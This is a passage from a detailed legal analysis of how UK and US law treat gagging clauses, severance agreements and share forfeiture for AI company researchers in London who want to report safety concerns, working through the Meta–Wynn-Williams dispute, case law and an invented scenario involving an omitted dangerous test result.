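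Meta claims $50,000 in damages for each breach of the severance agreement. This is not quite a fine, because Meta has to persuade the arbitrator to award it. Sixteen breaches would come to $800,000, which is more than the whole payout, and someone who gives a dozen interviews and a few talks could plausibly face that many claims. Because the damages go on rising with every public appearance, a leaver can't work out the maximum loss in advance, as they could if speaking meant losing their equity.

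Section 202A, the new law that Haigh was supporting, would not have helped Wynn-Williams, because it covers only new agreements.

In 2026 Meta and Wynn-Williams disputed what the order meant. Wynn-Williams kept speaking in the UK about subjects such as AI and digital warfare, and says she never mentioned Meta or the book. In March Meta asked the arbitrator now in charge of the case to impose a penalty of $1,500 for each alleged breach, on top of the damages. One of Meta's lawyers had photographed her at an event. In April the arbitrator left the request undecided, but said Wynn-Williams had probably broken the order if she chose to appear somewhere knowing that her presence was likely to encourage sales of the book.

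On 31 May she sat silently through a panel at the Hay Festival in Wales, where the organisers had agreed not to sell the book. Meta still asked for further penalties under the order, which had begun with a ban on disparaging comments. It accepted that she had said nothing, but argued that the other panellists were critics of the company and that her silence had itself drawn attention to the book.

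Wynn-Williams sued on 25 June 2026, asking the federal court to lift the order and declare the severance agreement unenforceable. Meta responded that she had broken her agreement and written a book full of inaccuracies (Fortune, 2026). At a later hearing, according to Law360, Meta argued that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she took the money. The arbitrator had scheduled the full hearing for October, but no result appears to be public. The order still seems to be in force, since *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) described her on 4 December as still living under it. A week earlier, she wrote in an essay for the Guardian that she often starts to say something and then stops.

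### Whistleblowing policies and the contracts behind them

Wynn-Williams says she spoke out partly because she trusted Meta's public statements. In 2018 Facebook announced it would no longer force staff to take sexual harassment claims to arbitration. In 2022 Meta's board told shareholders that it did not require staff to sign employment agreements with non-disparagement clauses that would stop them from discussing workplace conduct. She argues that these statements prevent Meta from enforcing her agreement.

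Meta can argue that neither statement covers her case. The board was describing employment agreements, and hers was a severance agreement. The 2018 announcement was about claims that employees bring, whereas Meta brought this claim against a former employee. Her argument may still succeed, because an ordinary reader of either statement would probably have thought that the company would no longer silence people about harassment. But a departing employee would be much safer relying on a signed letter of release than on such a statement.

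OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy, the Raising Concerns Policy, in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy gives staff several ways to report a concern inside the company, including an anonymous hotline, and forbids retaliation. It also recognises their right to go to government agencies, which the whistleblowers had said OpenAI's contracts denied, so it is an improvement if the contracts now match it. A worker in London would need to check whether the references to agencies and protected rights extend beyond American ones.

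In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for more than a right to go to regulators in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to enforce any ban on criticism about risks, and not to retaliate for such criticism by withholding vested equity. They also wanted staff to be free to go public with confidential information about risks until the company had set up an adequate anonymous way to report them to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Anthropic's promise on non-disparagement meets part of the first request. Companies have been much less willing to let staff decide when to publish confidential information.

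### Why AI companies want secrecy

Google defended DeepMind's contracts by pointing to "the sensitive nature of our work", and said it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests. AI companies do have secrets worth protecting, and the most valuable are a model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, but anyone who copies its weights can run it without paying to train it. They can also retrain it to remove the safeguards against misuse, and the company can't recall the copy.

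AI companies have reason to worry about insiders taking their secrets. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with stealing more than 500 files about the company's AI chips and the software that runs them, while secretly working for Chinese companies. Training methods can also be valuable, and an employee can take them to a competitor without copying a file.

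These reasons justify a strict duty not to take weights, code or unpublished methods, but not a lifelong ban on criticism. A former employee who says that managers ignored a warning gives a competitor nothing to copy, and an ordinary confidentiality clause already prohibits leaking trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up their standard non-disparagement terms in 2024 but kept their confidentiality terms, which suggests that they didn't need to ban criticism to protect their secrets.

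Safety information is harder to classify. A regulator may be unable to judge how serious a failure was if it is told only that a model "failed a test", but a full report might explain how to make the model help with a cyberattack. A company can reasonably object to a newspaper publishing that report. It has a much weaker case for keeping it from a regulator that can hold it securely, and almost none for forbidding staff to tell the regulator that the report exists.

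## Does UK law reach an equity agreement with an American parent company?

An AI researcher in London may have an employment contract with a British subsidiary and a share agreement, governed by American law, with its American parent. Section 43J of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* applies only to an agreement "between a worker and his employer". If the parent isn't the employer, a confidentiality clause in its share agreement may fall outside the section, even if the same clause would be void in the employment contract.

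No reported decision appears to settle this. English courts have ruled on several American bonus and share plans, but those disputes involved people who left for competitors, not whistleblowers. The rulings are more helpful to a worker on the question of which court should hear the dispute than on whether section 43J applies.

### How one American share plan worked

James Petter ran the UK and Ireland business of EMC, a data-storage company based in Massachusetts. According to Mr Justice Cooke (2015) in *Petter v EMC Europe Ltd & Anor*, a British subsidiary, EMC Europe, employed him on a salary that reached £231,000. The parent, EMC Corporation, granted him share units worth between about £49,000 and £651,000 a year. The share units made up roughly 35% to 57% of his total rewards in all but one year, although EMC disputed the figures.

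The plan let the parent cancel awards, or take back shares already delivered, if a senior employee engaged in "Detrimental Activity". This included breaking the company's Key Employee Agreement, which dealt with confidentiality and competition, or "any rule, policy, procedure or guideline of the Company". A parent could use wording that broad to try to cancel shares over an unauthorised conversation with a regulator, even though the plan had no confidentiality clause of its own. If a court found that an employee had engaged in such activity, the employee also had to pay EMC's legal costs.

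In January 2015 Petter resigned to join a competitor, Pure Storage. EMC Corporation cancelled his unvested units and rescinded 8,721 shares that had vested in the previous six months.

### Can the parent count as the employer?

A worker's most promising argument probably rests on section 43K, which widens the meaning of "worker" and "employer" throughout the whistleblowing rules, including section 43J. Under *Extension of meaning of "worker" etc. for Part IVA* (2014), a worker includes someone whom a third party has "introduced or supplied" to do work for another organisation, provided the individual did not substantially determine their own terms. Whoever did substantially determine those terms counts as an employer under section 43K(2). The rule mainly helps agency workers, but its wording doesn't exclude companies in the same group.

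In *McTigue v University Hospital Bristol NHS Foundation Trust*, Mrs Justice Simler applied section 43K to a woman whom an agency employed and supplied to an NHS trust. The judge held that the woman's employment by the agency did not prevent her from relying on the section against the trust. The trust was also an employer if it had substantially determined the terms of her work, even if the agency had done so too. The Court of Appeal took the same approach in 2017 in a claim by a junior doctor, Chris Day.

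A researcher could therefore argue that the British subsidiary supplies them to the American parent. The argument would be strongest for someone who reports to a manager in San Francisco, works only on the parent's models and was hired on terms that head office set. It would also help if the subsidiary sold research services to the parent. Petter would have struggled to make this argument, because EMC Europe provided no services to EMC Corporation and he had never worked within the parent's organisation. An AI company could reply that the researcher works for the subsidiary, and that taking direction from head office is normal in an international group. No appellate court appears to have decided whether section 43K covers this arrangement.

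The parent's terms may also have become part of the employment contract. EMC's Key Employee Agreement appeared in the handbook for British staff, so it bound Petter under his contract with EMC Europe as well as under the share agreements. Section 43J would apply to a gagging clause in such a handbook. If the share plan cancels units for "breach" of that clause, the researcher can argue that there was no breach because the clause is void.

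But a company could try to avoid this through the wording of its share plan. EMC took no position on whether the non-compete in Petter's British contract was enforceable, and argued that it could treat the forbidden conduct as Detrimental Activity "regardless of the enforceability" of the contract. A share plan with similar wording could penalise a disclosure without relying on a valid promise of silence. Whether section 43J would prevent that is untested.

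A court might also look beyond the written contracts and treat the parent as the real employer, but without section 43K a researcher would probably find this difficult to argue. The Supreme Court has interpreted employment law generously in other contexts. In *Uber v Aslam* (2021) it held that judges deciding who is a worker should start with the purpose of the legislation, not the written contract. In *Gilham v Ministry of Justice* (2019) it extended whistleblowing protection to judges on human rights grounds. However, Cooke held that Petter's employer under English law was EMC Europe, and that EMC Corporation was an employer only under European rules on jurisdiction. In *United Taxis v Comolly* (2023), the Employment Appeal Tribunal also rejected a finding that a taxi driver had two employers at once for the same work.

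Section 203 of the 1996 Act applies to "any" agreement, so it does not matter which company is the employer. It should void a term in a parent's share plan that bars a worker from bringing a whistleblowing claim, unless the term forms part of a valid settlement. A researcher could go further and argue that section 203 also voids a gagging clause, because the clause limits the operation of the whistleblowing rules. The company would have a good answer, because Parliament dealt with gagging clauses specifically in section 43J and confined that section to agreements with an employer.

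A simpler solution is for the British subsidiary to sign the share agreement too. The document would then be an agreement with the employer, even if the parent is also a party.

### What happens if the agreement chooses American law?

A company can't avoid the 1996 Act just by choosing American law, because section 204 makes it "immaterial" whether UK law governs a person's employment. The worker still needs a sufficiently strong connection with Great Britain, which someone who lives and works in London for a British subsidiary will have. However, section 204 does not make the parent company an employer.

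British courts also apply the Rome I Regulation, EU rules on which country's law governs a contract, which the UK kept after Brexit. Article 8 lets an employer and employee choose the law for an employment contract, but their choice can't remove protections that the employee could not have signed away under the law that would otherwise have applied. That is normally the law of the country where the employee habitually works. For a London researcher it is English law, under which employees can't sign away the protection of section 43J.

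Article 9 allows a court to apply its own country's "overriding mandatory provisions" whatever law governs the contract. These are rules that the country regards as crucial for safeguarding its public interests. There is a good argument that section 43J is one, because it helps people to report crimes and public dangers, and section 204 shows that Parliament didn't want a choice of foreign law to displace it. No court appears to have decided whether section 43J qualifies.

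The most useful judgment on share and bonus agreements is by Mr Justice Field (2007), in *Duarte v The Black and Decker Corporation & Anor*, which applied the treaty that preceded Rome I. Alexandre Duarte was a vice president at Black and Decker's European subsidiary in Slough. In January 2007 he signed an agreement, governed by Maryland law, that let him stay in a cash bonus plan. In return he promised not to work for ten named corporate groups for two years after leaving. All but one of the 156 employees offered the same agreement signed it. Six months after signing, Duarte resigned to join Ryobi, which belonged to one of the ten groups.

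Field held that the bonus agreement was an employment contract for the purposes of the treaty because it was part of Duarte's overall employment package, even though he had not promised in it to do any work. If the treaty did not cover the agreement, companies could avoid protections for employees by moving some terms into a side agreement. This reasoning should also apply to an AI company's share agreement.

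He then decided that a choice of foreign law could remove the protection of English law on non-competes, because that law belonged to the general law of contract. But he gave provisions in the Employment Rights Act 1996 as examples of protections that such a choice could not remove. That is encouraging for a whistleblower, since section 43J is in that Act.

Article 8 would preserve section 43J with its existing limits, so a researcher would have to win two arguments. A judge could follow *Duarte*, treat the share agreement as an employment contract and apply section 43J despite a choice of Delaware law, but still find that the section does not cover a promise made to the parent.

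Field's judgment also supports an argument that does not depend on section 43J. He said that an English court would refuse to enforce Duarte's promises if they were valid in Maryland but contrary to English public policy, because Duarte worked in England and wanted another job there. Rome I contains a similar exception. Judges have long refused on public policy grounds to enforce secrecy about serious wrongdoing, whoever the employer is. A researcher who reports a crime to a British regulator could rely on this if the parent sued in England for breach of confidence. Field did not need the exception, because he found that the promises were also unenforceable under Maryland law. They covered about 500 companies, including some that did not compete with Black & Decker.

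### Which country's courts hear the dispute?

All these arguments depend on a court applying British rules. Rome I does not bind American judges, and American share plans often require disputes to go to a court in a particular state. English courts can issue an anti-suit injunction, which orders a person or company not to pursue a case abroad.

The leading case involved London brokers in the Marsh & McLennan group, whose bonus agreements were with companies other than their direct employer. The agreements provided for cash awards paid over several years and gave New York courts exclusive jurisdiction. Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Samengo-Turner v J & H Marsh & McLennan (Services) Limited* (2007) notes that the brokers could have to repay the awards in some circumstances. When the brokers resigned to join a rival, companies in the group sued them in New York, and the court there accepted the case.

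The Court of Appeal in London ordered the companies to stop. It held that nobody could work out the brokers' terms of employment without reading the bonus agreements, which added duties such as confidentiality and co-operation. Under EU rules, an employer could sue an employee only where the employee was domiciled, and the court treated the American companies as employers for this purpose. Lord Justice Tuckey thought a multinational business "must expect to be subject to the employment laws" of the places its staff worked.

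Petter relied on this decision when EMC sued him in Massachusetts. Cooke accepted that English courts could hear Petter's claim against the parent, but refused to stop the American case, noting that Petter had agreed to the Massachusetts courts and that a judge there had just upheld the agreement. In July 2015 the Court of Appeal overturned his refusal. In its view, courts should ordinarily grant an injunction in such cases to protect the employee (Hart, 2015, *The effectiveness of a US exclusive jurisdiction clause*).

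Before the judges announced their decision, EMC tried to get an American ruling. It asked the Massachusetts court for summary judgment on what McDermott's *Ruling on UK Executive's Lawsuit Involving U.S.-Based Stock Option Plan* describes as a $2.3 million claim. It also asked for an order stopping Petter's English case, which the court granted, according to BDBF. The Court of Appeal criticised EMC for trying to get judgment first and ordered it to withdraw its request for summary judgment.

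Some lawyers think these injunctions go too far. Professor Adrian Briggs objected that the brokers had "trousered" the benefits of their bonus agreements and then asked a court to free them from the burdens. Lord Justice Vos had similar doubts in *Petter* but considered himself bound by the earlier case. Lord Justice Sales defended the rule because employees usually have less bargaining power than employers. His argument is stronger for a junior researcher who has to accept a standard share plan than for a highly paid executive with a lawyer.

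### The rules since Brexit

Under section 15C of the *Civil Jurisdiction and Judgments Act 1982*, an employer can sue an employee domiciled in the UK only in the part of the UK where the employee is domiciled. The employee can sue the employer where the employee habitually works, even if the employer is based abroad. Under section 15D, a contrary agreement on jurisdiction has no legal force unless the parties made it after the dispute arose or it gives the employee a wider choice of courts. Someone who has lived in the UK for three months normally counts as domiciled there, unless the other side proves that the person lacks a substantial connection with the country.

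In *Gagliardi v Evolution Capital Management LLC* (2023), Mr Justice Foxton enforced the new rule for an American trader who lived in London with his children. The trader's contract placed him in the company's Nevada office but allowed remote work, and in practice he worked in London. He sued the company there for an unpaid bonus. On the evening that mediation failed, the company sued him in New York for a declaration that it owed him nothing and for the return of earlier bonuses.

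Foxton held that *Samengo-Turner* and *Petter* still bound him, so he barred the company from pursuing the New York case. He did not order it to drop the case, partly because the company wanted to challenge those rulings in a higher court. BDBF's *Successfully obtaining the first post Brexit employment anti suit injunction* calls the injunction the first of its kind under section 15C.

Gagliardi's contract of employment was with the American company, so Foxton did not have to decide whether a parent that only grants shares is an "employer" under section 15C. Such a parent probably is, because the section was meant to preserve the old protection and the 1982 Act requires courts to consider earlier European principles. A London researcher therefore has a good chance of keeping a lawsuit over the shares in England, even if section 43J does not cover the share agreement. But the English judge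 may apply American law to much of the dispute. In *Petter*, Cooke expected an English court to apply Massachusetts law to the share plan.

### Arbitration and American court orders

A clause requiring private arbitration is harder to avoid than one choosing an American court. Sections 15B and 15C, which protect consumers and employees, apply only to matters within the scope of the old EU regulation, which excluded arbitration. In *Soleymani v Nifty Gateway* (2022), the Court of Appeal held that this exclusion prevented an art collector from using the consumer rules to challenge a New York arbitration clause, but that an English court could still decide whether the clause bound him.

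The researcher would be in a stronger position with a whistleblowing claim in an employment tribunal, because section 203 voids most agreements not to bring one. In *Clyde & Co v Bates van Winkelhof* (2011), a law firm asked the High Court to pause a partner's whistleblowing claim while the parties followed the dispute procedure in their partnership agreement, whose final step was arbitration. The court refused, because the procedure was void insofar as it would keep her out of the tribunal.

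That does not stop the parent from starting its own arbitration in the US over a breach of the share agreement, as Meta did against Sarah Wynn-Williams over her severance agreement. The researcher might ask an English court for an injunction, but would first have to show that the arbitration clause was invalid or did not cover the dispute. If the parent won and tried to enforce the award in England, the researcher could argue that enforcement was contrary to public policy. Judges rarely accept that argument, although they would be more likely to accept it if the award punished someone for reporting a crime to a regulator.

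An American court order does not take effect automatically in England. English courts will generally enforce a foreign judgment for a fixed sum of money if the foreign court had jurisdiction under English rules, but they won't directly enforce a foreign injunction against speaking. A researcher who defends the case on its merits in America would normally be treated as having accepted that court's jurisdiction, so it is risky to file a full defence there before getting advice in England. Under section 33 of the Civil Jurisdiction and Judgments Act 1982, appearing only to dispute jurisdiction does not count as accepting it.

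Section 32 of the same Act can prevent recognition of a foreign judgment if someone brought the case in breach of an agreement to resolve the dispute elsewhere. IISTL's *Anti-suit injunctions (or rather anti-enforcement injunctions) again* discusses this rule in a case about an arbitration clause. The section won't usually help a researcher whose share agreement chose the American court. The better argument is that this choice has no legal force under section 15D, so the American court had no jurisdiction that English courts should recognise. In *Petter*, Cooke thought the losing party in each country could probably resist enforcement in the other.

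A parent may be able to cancel shares without going to court, because it controls the share register or the account that holds the units and can record them as forfeited. Cooke noted that even if Petter won a declaration in England, he might have to get it recognised in Massachusetts to obtain his shares, or else claim damages. The parent needs an English court only if it wants money or shares that the researcher already has.

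### Does cancelling shares "preclude" disclosure?

Even if the parent is an employer, section 43J voids a term only if it "purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. A company could argue that a forfeiture term leaves the researcher free to speak, even if doing so means losing, for example, £60,000 of vested share units.

The effect of section 43J depends on how the term is worded. If the term forbids disclosure and cancels the units for breach, section 43J voids the ban to the extent that it covers protected disclosures, so making one is not a breach and does not trigger the forfeiture. A plan is a harder case if it contains no promise of silence but makes units lapse when the holder discloses confidential information. A plan that lets a committee cancel units for conduct it considers "detrimental" is harder still, because nobody can tell that it covers whistleblowing until the committee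 cancels a whistleblower's units.

The company has some support for a narrow reading. In Dr Ajaz's case, the Employment Appeal Tribunal distinguished between stopping a disclosure and removing a remedy for retaliation. Delaware's courts, which hear many disputes about share plans, have accepted a similar distinction in disputes over competition. In *LKQ v Rutledge* (2024), the state's Supreme Court held that a company reclaiming share awards from an employee who joined a competitor did not have to show that the restriction was reasonable, although it would have to do so to enforce a non-compete. The court reasoned that the employee could still choose to compete and give up the benefit, while an injunction would remove that choice.

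English judges have been more sceptical of this reasoning. In *Wyatt v Kreglinger and Fernau* (1933), a wool company had given a retired employee a pension on condition that he stay out of the wool trade. The Court of Appeal treated the condition as a restraint of trade, although he could compete if he was willing to lose the pension. But it held the whole arrangement unenforceable, including the pension, so he gained nothing. In *Bull v Pitney-Bowes* (1967), the High Court struck down a pension rule that put a retired worker's pension at risk if he joined a competitor. Section 43J would leave a whistleblower better off than the pensioner in *Wyatt*, because it voids only the offending provision and not the award.

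If the company were right that a term attaching a financial cost to disclosure doesn't "preclude" it, an employer could defeat section 43J by replacing every ban with a large enough forfeiture. An ordinary confidentiality clause also attaches a cost to disclosure, because it makes workers liable for damages if they speak. A court that takes the section's purpose seriously should therefore treat a forfeiture aimed at disclosure as a ban. It may be less willing to do so where the plan cancels units for misconduct generally and the worker's real complaint is about how the company has used that term. No appellate court appears to have ruled on either kind of term.

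### Claiming compensation for lost shares

A researcher who loses shares because of a protected disclosure, even after leaving the company, may be able to claim for detriment without proving that the forfeiture term was void. A tribunal can award the value of the shares, but it can't make the parent reissue them.

The main difficulty is again that the parent may not count as an employer. If section 43K makes it one, section 47B covers its decision to cancel the units. Otherwise, the researcher needs to show that the subsidiary, or somebody acting for it, played a part in the cancellation. The subsidiary could be liable if, for example, a London manager recommended the cancellation because of the disclosure. In *Petter* there was some evidence that subsidiaries were involved in allocating share units, so a researcher should ask for any messages between London and head office about the decision.

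It is harder to show that the parent acted as the subsidiary's agent, because a parent usually makes decisions about its own shares on its own behalf. The argument would be stronger if the subsidiary had left its disciplinary decisions to the parent's staff. Individuals can also be liable. In *Timis v Osipov* (2018), the Court of Appeal upheld an award against two directors who had caused a chief executive to be dismissed for whistleblowing. An American executive who took a similar decision on a British subsidiary's behalf could face the same kind of claim, though the claimant might have to go to court in America to collect the money.

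The company may say that it cancelled the units because the researcher broke a confidentiality clause, not because of the disclosure. Tribunals can sometimes separate a disclosure from the way someone made it, as when a worker hacks into a colleague's account to get evidence. But if the only breach was telling a regulator about a danger, the breach and the protected disclosure are the same act, and the company would have trouble explaining why it objected to one and not the other.

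The rule against penalties is another possible defence, and Petter relied on it in his English claim. Under *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015), a term is an unenforceable penalty if its punishment for a breach of contract is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in having the contract performed. A forfeiture of £60,000 for any breach of confidence, however small, might be a penalty under this test. But the Supreme Court there upheld terms under which a businessman who broke his non-compete could lose up to $44 million in payments from the sale of his company. It regarded those terms as part of the price of the business.

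The penalty rule has two further weaknesses. It applies only to a breach of contract, so it may not cover a plan that makes silence a condition of keeping the shares. It is also part of the general law of contract, so on Field's reasoning in *Duarte*, a choice of American law could displace it. The researcher might then have to rely on Delaware's or California's own rule against penalties.

### Protections that may come with an American contract

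American law can also limit what the parent may demand. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute.

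SB 53 bars these developers from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers, and from retaliating against one who reports them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem.

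SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a safety team would usually qualify, but an engineer who discovers the same problem while working on another product might not. A separate ban in SB 53 protects disclosures under California's general whistleblowing law, which covers reports to public bodies about suspected lawbreaking.

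It is doubtful whether staff in London qualify. The definition of a covered employee doesn't mention where the person works, but California's courts presume that state laws don't apply to conduct outside the state unless the legislature intended them to. A researcher employed by a British subsidiary may also not be an employee of the developer. The researcher's best argument would be that the parent wrote the share agreement in California and would enforce it from there.

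A clause specifying California law would help a researcher. In *Gravquick v Trimble* (2003), a federal appeals court allowed a Danish company to rely on a California law protecting equipment dealers, because its contract specified California law and the statute had no geographical limit. A researcher could argue that SB 53 has no such limit either. But the equity plan may specify Delaware law, and even if the argument succeeded, SB 53 would not protect a report to a British regulator, which is not on its list of recipients.

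US federal law gives narrower protection to people who disclose trade secrets. Since May 2016, section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the US Code has given them immunity under federal and state trade-secret law for some disclosures. The disclosure must be made in confidence to an American federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, and solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. The immunity also covers disclosure in a court filing made under seal. It applies to any "individual", so a London researcher can rely on it if the parent sues under American trade-secret law. It does not cover a claim under English law or a disclosure to a British official, and it does not expressly prevent a company from cancelling shares or suing for breach of contract.

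Employers have to mention this immunity in agreements with employees, contractors and consultants about confidential information, or refer to a policy that does. An employer that leaves out the notice can't recover punitive damages or its legal fees from that person under the federal trade-secrets law. Many American agreements therefore contain a paragraph about the immunity, which a company may leave in the version it gives staff in London. A researcher there could read the paragraph as a complete list of permitted disclosures and wrongly conclude that the agreement bars them from going to British regulators.

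## What could a UK AI researcher disclose under such terms?

Whether a researcher can safely speak depends on whom she tells and which document contains her confidentiality clause. The following case is invented, but its terms resemble ones American companies have used.

A researcher works in London for the British subsidiary of an AI company whose parent is incorporated in Delaware. She holds vested shares in the parent worth £600,000. In tests she helped run, a new model gave usable instructions for making a toxic gas. The parent then released the model with a safety report that left those results out. Managers tell her they fixed the problem before release, but she doesn't believe them.

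She decides to leave, and the subsidiary offers her £60,000 to sign a severance agreement. If she accepts, three documents will restrict her:

- her employment contract with the subsidiary, under English law, which forbids her to disclose test results
- the severance agreement with the subsidiary, also under English law, in which she promises never to disparage the group
- her equity agreement with the parent, under Delaware law, with a new amendment that lets the parent cancel her vested shares if she disparages the group or reveals its confidential information

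None of them has a carve-out for whistleblowing.

### Is the missing test result a kind of wrongdoing?

Section 43B does not mention misleading safety reports, so the researcher has to connect what the report left out to something on the section's list, most obviously danger to health or safety. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" in section 43B as meaning more probable than not, which could exclude a small chance of a disaster. But that case concerned a future breach of a legal obligation. She can also answer that people only need to be likely to be endangered, not harmed, and that a publicly available model that outputs instructions for making a toxic gas already endangers them.

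She could also rely on a breach of a legal obligation. The UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, according to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). But section 43B also covers breaches of foreign law, and California's SB 53 forbids the developers it covers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The California law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so the managers' claim to have fixed the problem matters here too. Before speaking, she should try to find out whether anyone retested the released version.

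The table assumes that the researcher's concern qualifies and that she has signed all the agreements. Section 43J applies in the same way to the employment contract and the severance agreement, because both are with her employer. Its application to the equity agreement is less clear, because the parent company may not count as an employer and a court might decide that a forfeiture term does not "preclude" disclosure.

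| Recipient | Likely to be protected? | Employment contract and severance agreement | Equity agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her lawyer | Yes | Void for this disclosure | Forfeiture unlikely |
| Her employer | Yes | Void for this disclosure | Forfeiture unlikely, but the wording may allow it |
| A prescribed person | Yes, if the concern fits the remit and she reasonably believes it is substantially true | Void for this disclosure | Uncertain, with a strong public-policy argument for her |
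| The AI Security Institute | Probably, if she told her employer first | Void if protected, otherwise probably binding | Uncertain |
| A journalist | Doubtful | Void if protected, otherwise probably binding | Forfeiture most likely to stand |

### Telling her lawyer or her employer

The researcher can tell her lawyer about the test results while getting legal advice, without having to show that her allegation is substantially true. The lawyer has a duty of confidentiality, so the parent company is unlikely to find out. The 1996 Act doesn't require the lawyer to be British, so getting advice from a Delaware lawyer on the equity agreement should count too. Asking a lawyer to pass the results to a newspaper would not count, because that isn't getting advice.

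The law also protects her if she tells the subsidiary. She could instead go straight to the parent company, because it is responsible for the report. The managers already know the results, so a claim for breach of confidence would make little sense.

The greater danger is that a company will retaliate and give another reason. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue that almost nobody could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. British law helps a little, because the employer in a detriment claim has to show why it acted.

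She should put her concern in writing and say which tests the report omitted and what the model did in them. The memo would meet one of the conditions for later telling the AI Security Institute or a journalist. But if she then signs a severance agreement that waives future claims, she may be unable to sue over later retaliation for the memo, as Mrs Darlington found.

### Which prescribed person covers AI safety?

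No prescribed person has a remit specifically for AI. Ministers set the list in *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* (2014). The latest changes took effect on 2 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026* (2026). New entries include the regulators of solicitors and of private security firms, as well as CIISA (2026), which takes reports from people in film, television, music and theatre. Some existing remits changed too, according to the update history of the government's *Whistleblowing* list, so a researcher should check the current wording before reporting anything.

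She therefore has to fit her concern into a remit designed for something else.

| Prescribed person | Relevant remit | Does her concern fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Business secretary | Company fraud and misconduct; consumer safety | Probably, if the public can use the model |
| Health secretary | Protecting the public in England from dangers to health | Arguably, because the tests involved a toxic gas |
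| Health and Safety Executive, or the local council | Public safety in connection with people's work | Arguably; the council usually enforces these rules in offices |
| Competition and Markets Authority | Services that harm consumers' interests | Arguably, if the report misled customers |
| Ofcom | Services regulated under the Online Safety Act 2023 | Only if the model is part of such a service |
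| Information Commissioner | Data protection and freedom of information | No, unless the tests also exposed personal data |
| Any MP | Any matter on the list | Yes, if it fits any other entry |

A reasonable mistake about the remit would not be fatal.

An MP may be the researcher's safest choice outside the company. The Order covers MPs for "any matter specified" in its list of remits, so she doesn't have to work out which regulator is responsible. It doesn't limit her to her own MP. It also covers members of the Scottish Parliament on the same terms, but not members of the House of Lords.

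However, an MP can't order the company to hand over its test results, and may want to discuss them publicly. In October 2026, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told a Commons committee about the safety concerns that led them to leave, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Parliamentary privilege prevents British courts from holding witnesses liable for evidence they give to a committee, but it may not cover a private letter to an MP. Sarah Wynn-Williams's case suggests that it doesn't bind an American arbitrator either.

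If the parent cancelled her shares over a report to an MP or a regulator, she could argue in an English court that upholding the forfeiture would be contrary to public policy. The argument is stronger for such a report than for a newspaper story, but the parent could cancel the shares first and leave her to sue.

### Could she go to the AI Security Institute?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) would be well placed to understand her evidence. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that this government research body tests leading models before release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities. But AISI is not a regulator and does not appear to be a prescribed person. Before the June 2026 amendment, the Order had no entry for AISI or the science secretary, and AISI is not among the additions that regulators and other bodies have announced since.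 In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed insufficient whistleblower protection among ten critical gaps in the UK's AI safety framework.

A disclosure to AISI therefore has to meet the same conditions as one to a journalist. It should meet them more easily, because whether a disclosure is reasonable depends partly on who receives it, and a government body can examine dangerous results without publishing them. If the researcher has already told her employer, or reasonably expects retaliation if she does, the law will probably protect her.

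The company could remove most of the doubt by allowing reports to AISI in the subsidiary's whistleblowing policy. Under section 43C(2), a worker who reports to an outsider through a procedure that the employer has authorised is treated as having told the employer, so the researcher would not have to meet the stricter conditions.

She might also argue that telling the AI Security Institute (AISI) amounts to telling the business secretary. AISI describes itself as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the Commons committee now oversees a combined Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. If AISI belongs to that department, its staff work for a minister whose remit covers company misconduct. This argument is untested, and under the government's *Whistleblowing* list, reports of company misconduct go to the Insolvency Service. Telling an MP and asking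 the MP to contact AISI would be safer.

AISI may also be unable to do much with her report. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it can't compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. The EU has a dedicated channel for reports about AI models and companies' internal governance, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI*. But EU bodies aren't on the British list either, so she would have to meet the stricter conditions to use that channel from London.

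### Going to a journalist

Suppose a researcher reports a danger to her employer, waits a month and gets no answer. She has met one of the extra conditions for going to the press, but a tribunal must still find that doing so was reasonable. It would consider how serious the danger was, whether it was continuing and what the company had done about her report. It might also ask why she didn't try an MP or a regulator first.

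She would also have a better case if she described the omission to the journalist without handing over the instructions for making the gas. She could lose her protection if she accepted a fee for the story. A tribunal might treat the failure as "exceptionally serious", since a toxic gas could kill many people, but she can't be sure of that in advance.

If the disclosure is unprotected, the subsidiary could seek damages or an injunction. She might have a public-interest defence at common law, but the severance agreement would count against her, as the settlements did against the newspaper in *ABC v Telegraph*.

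### The arithmetic of deterrence

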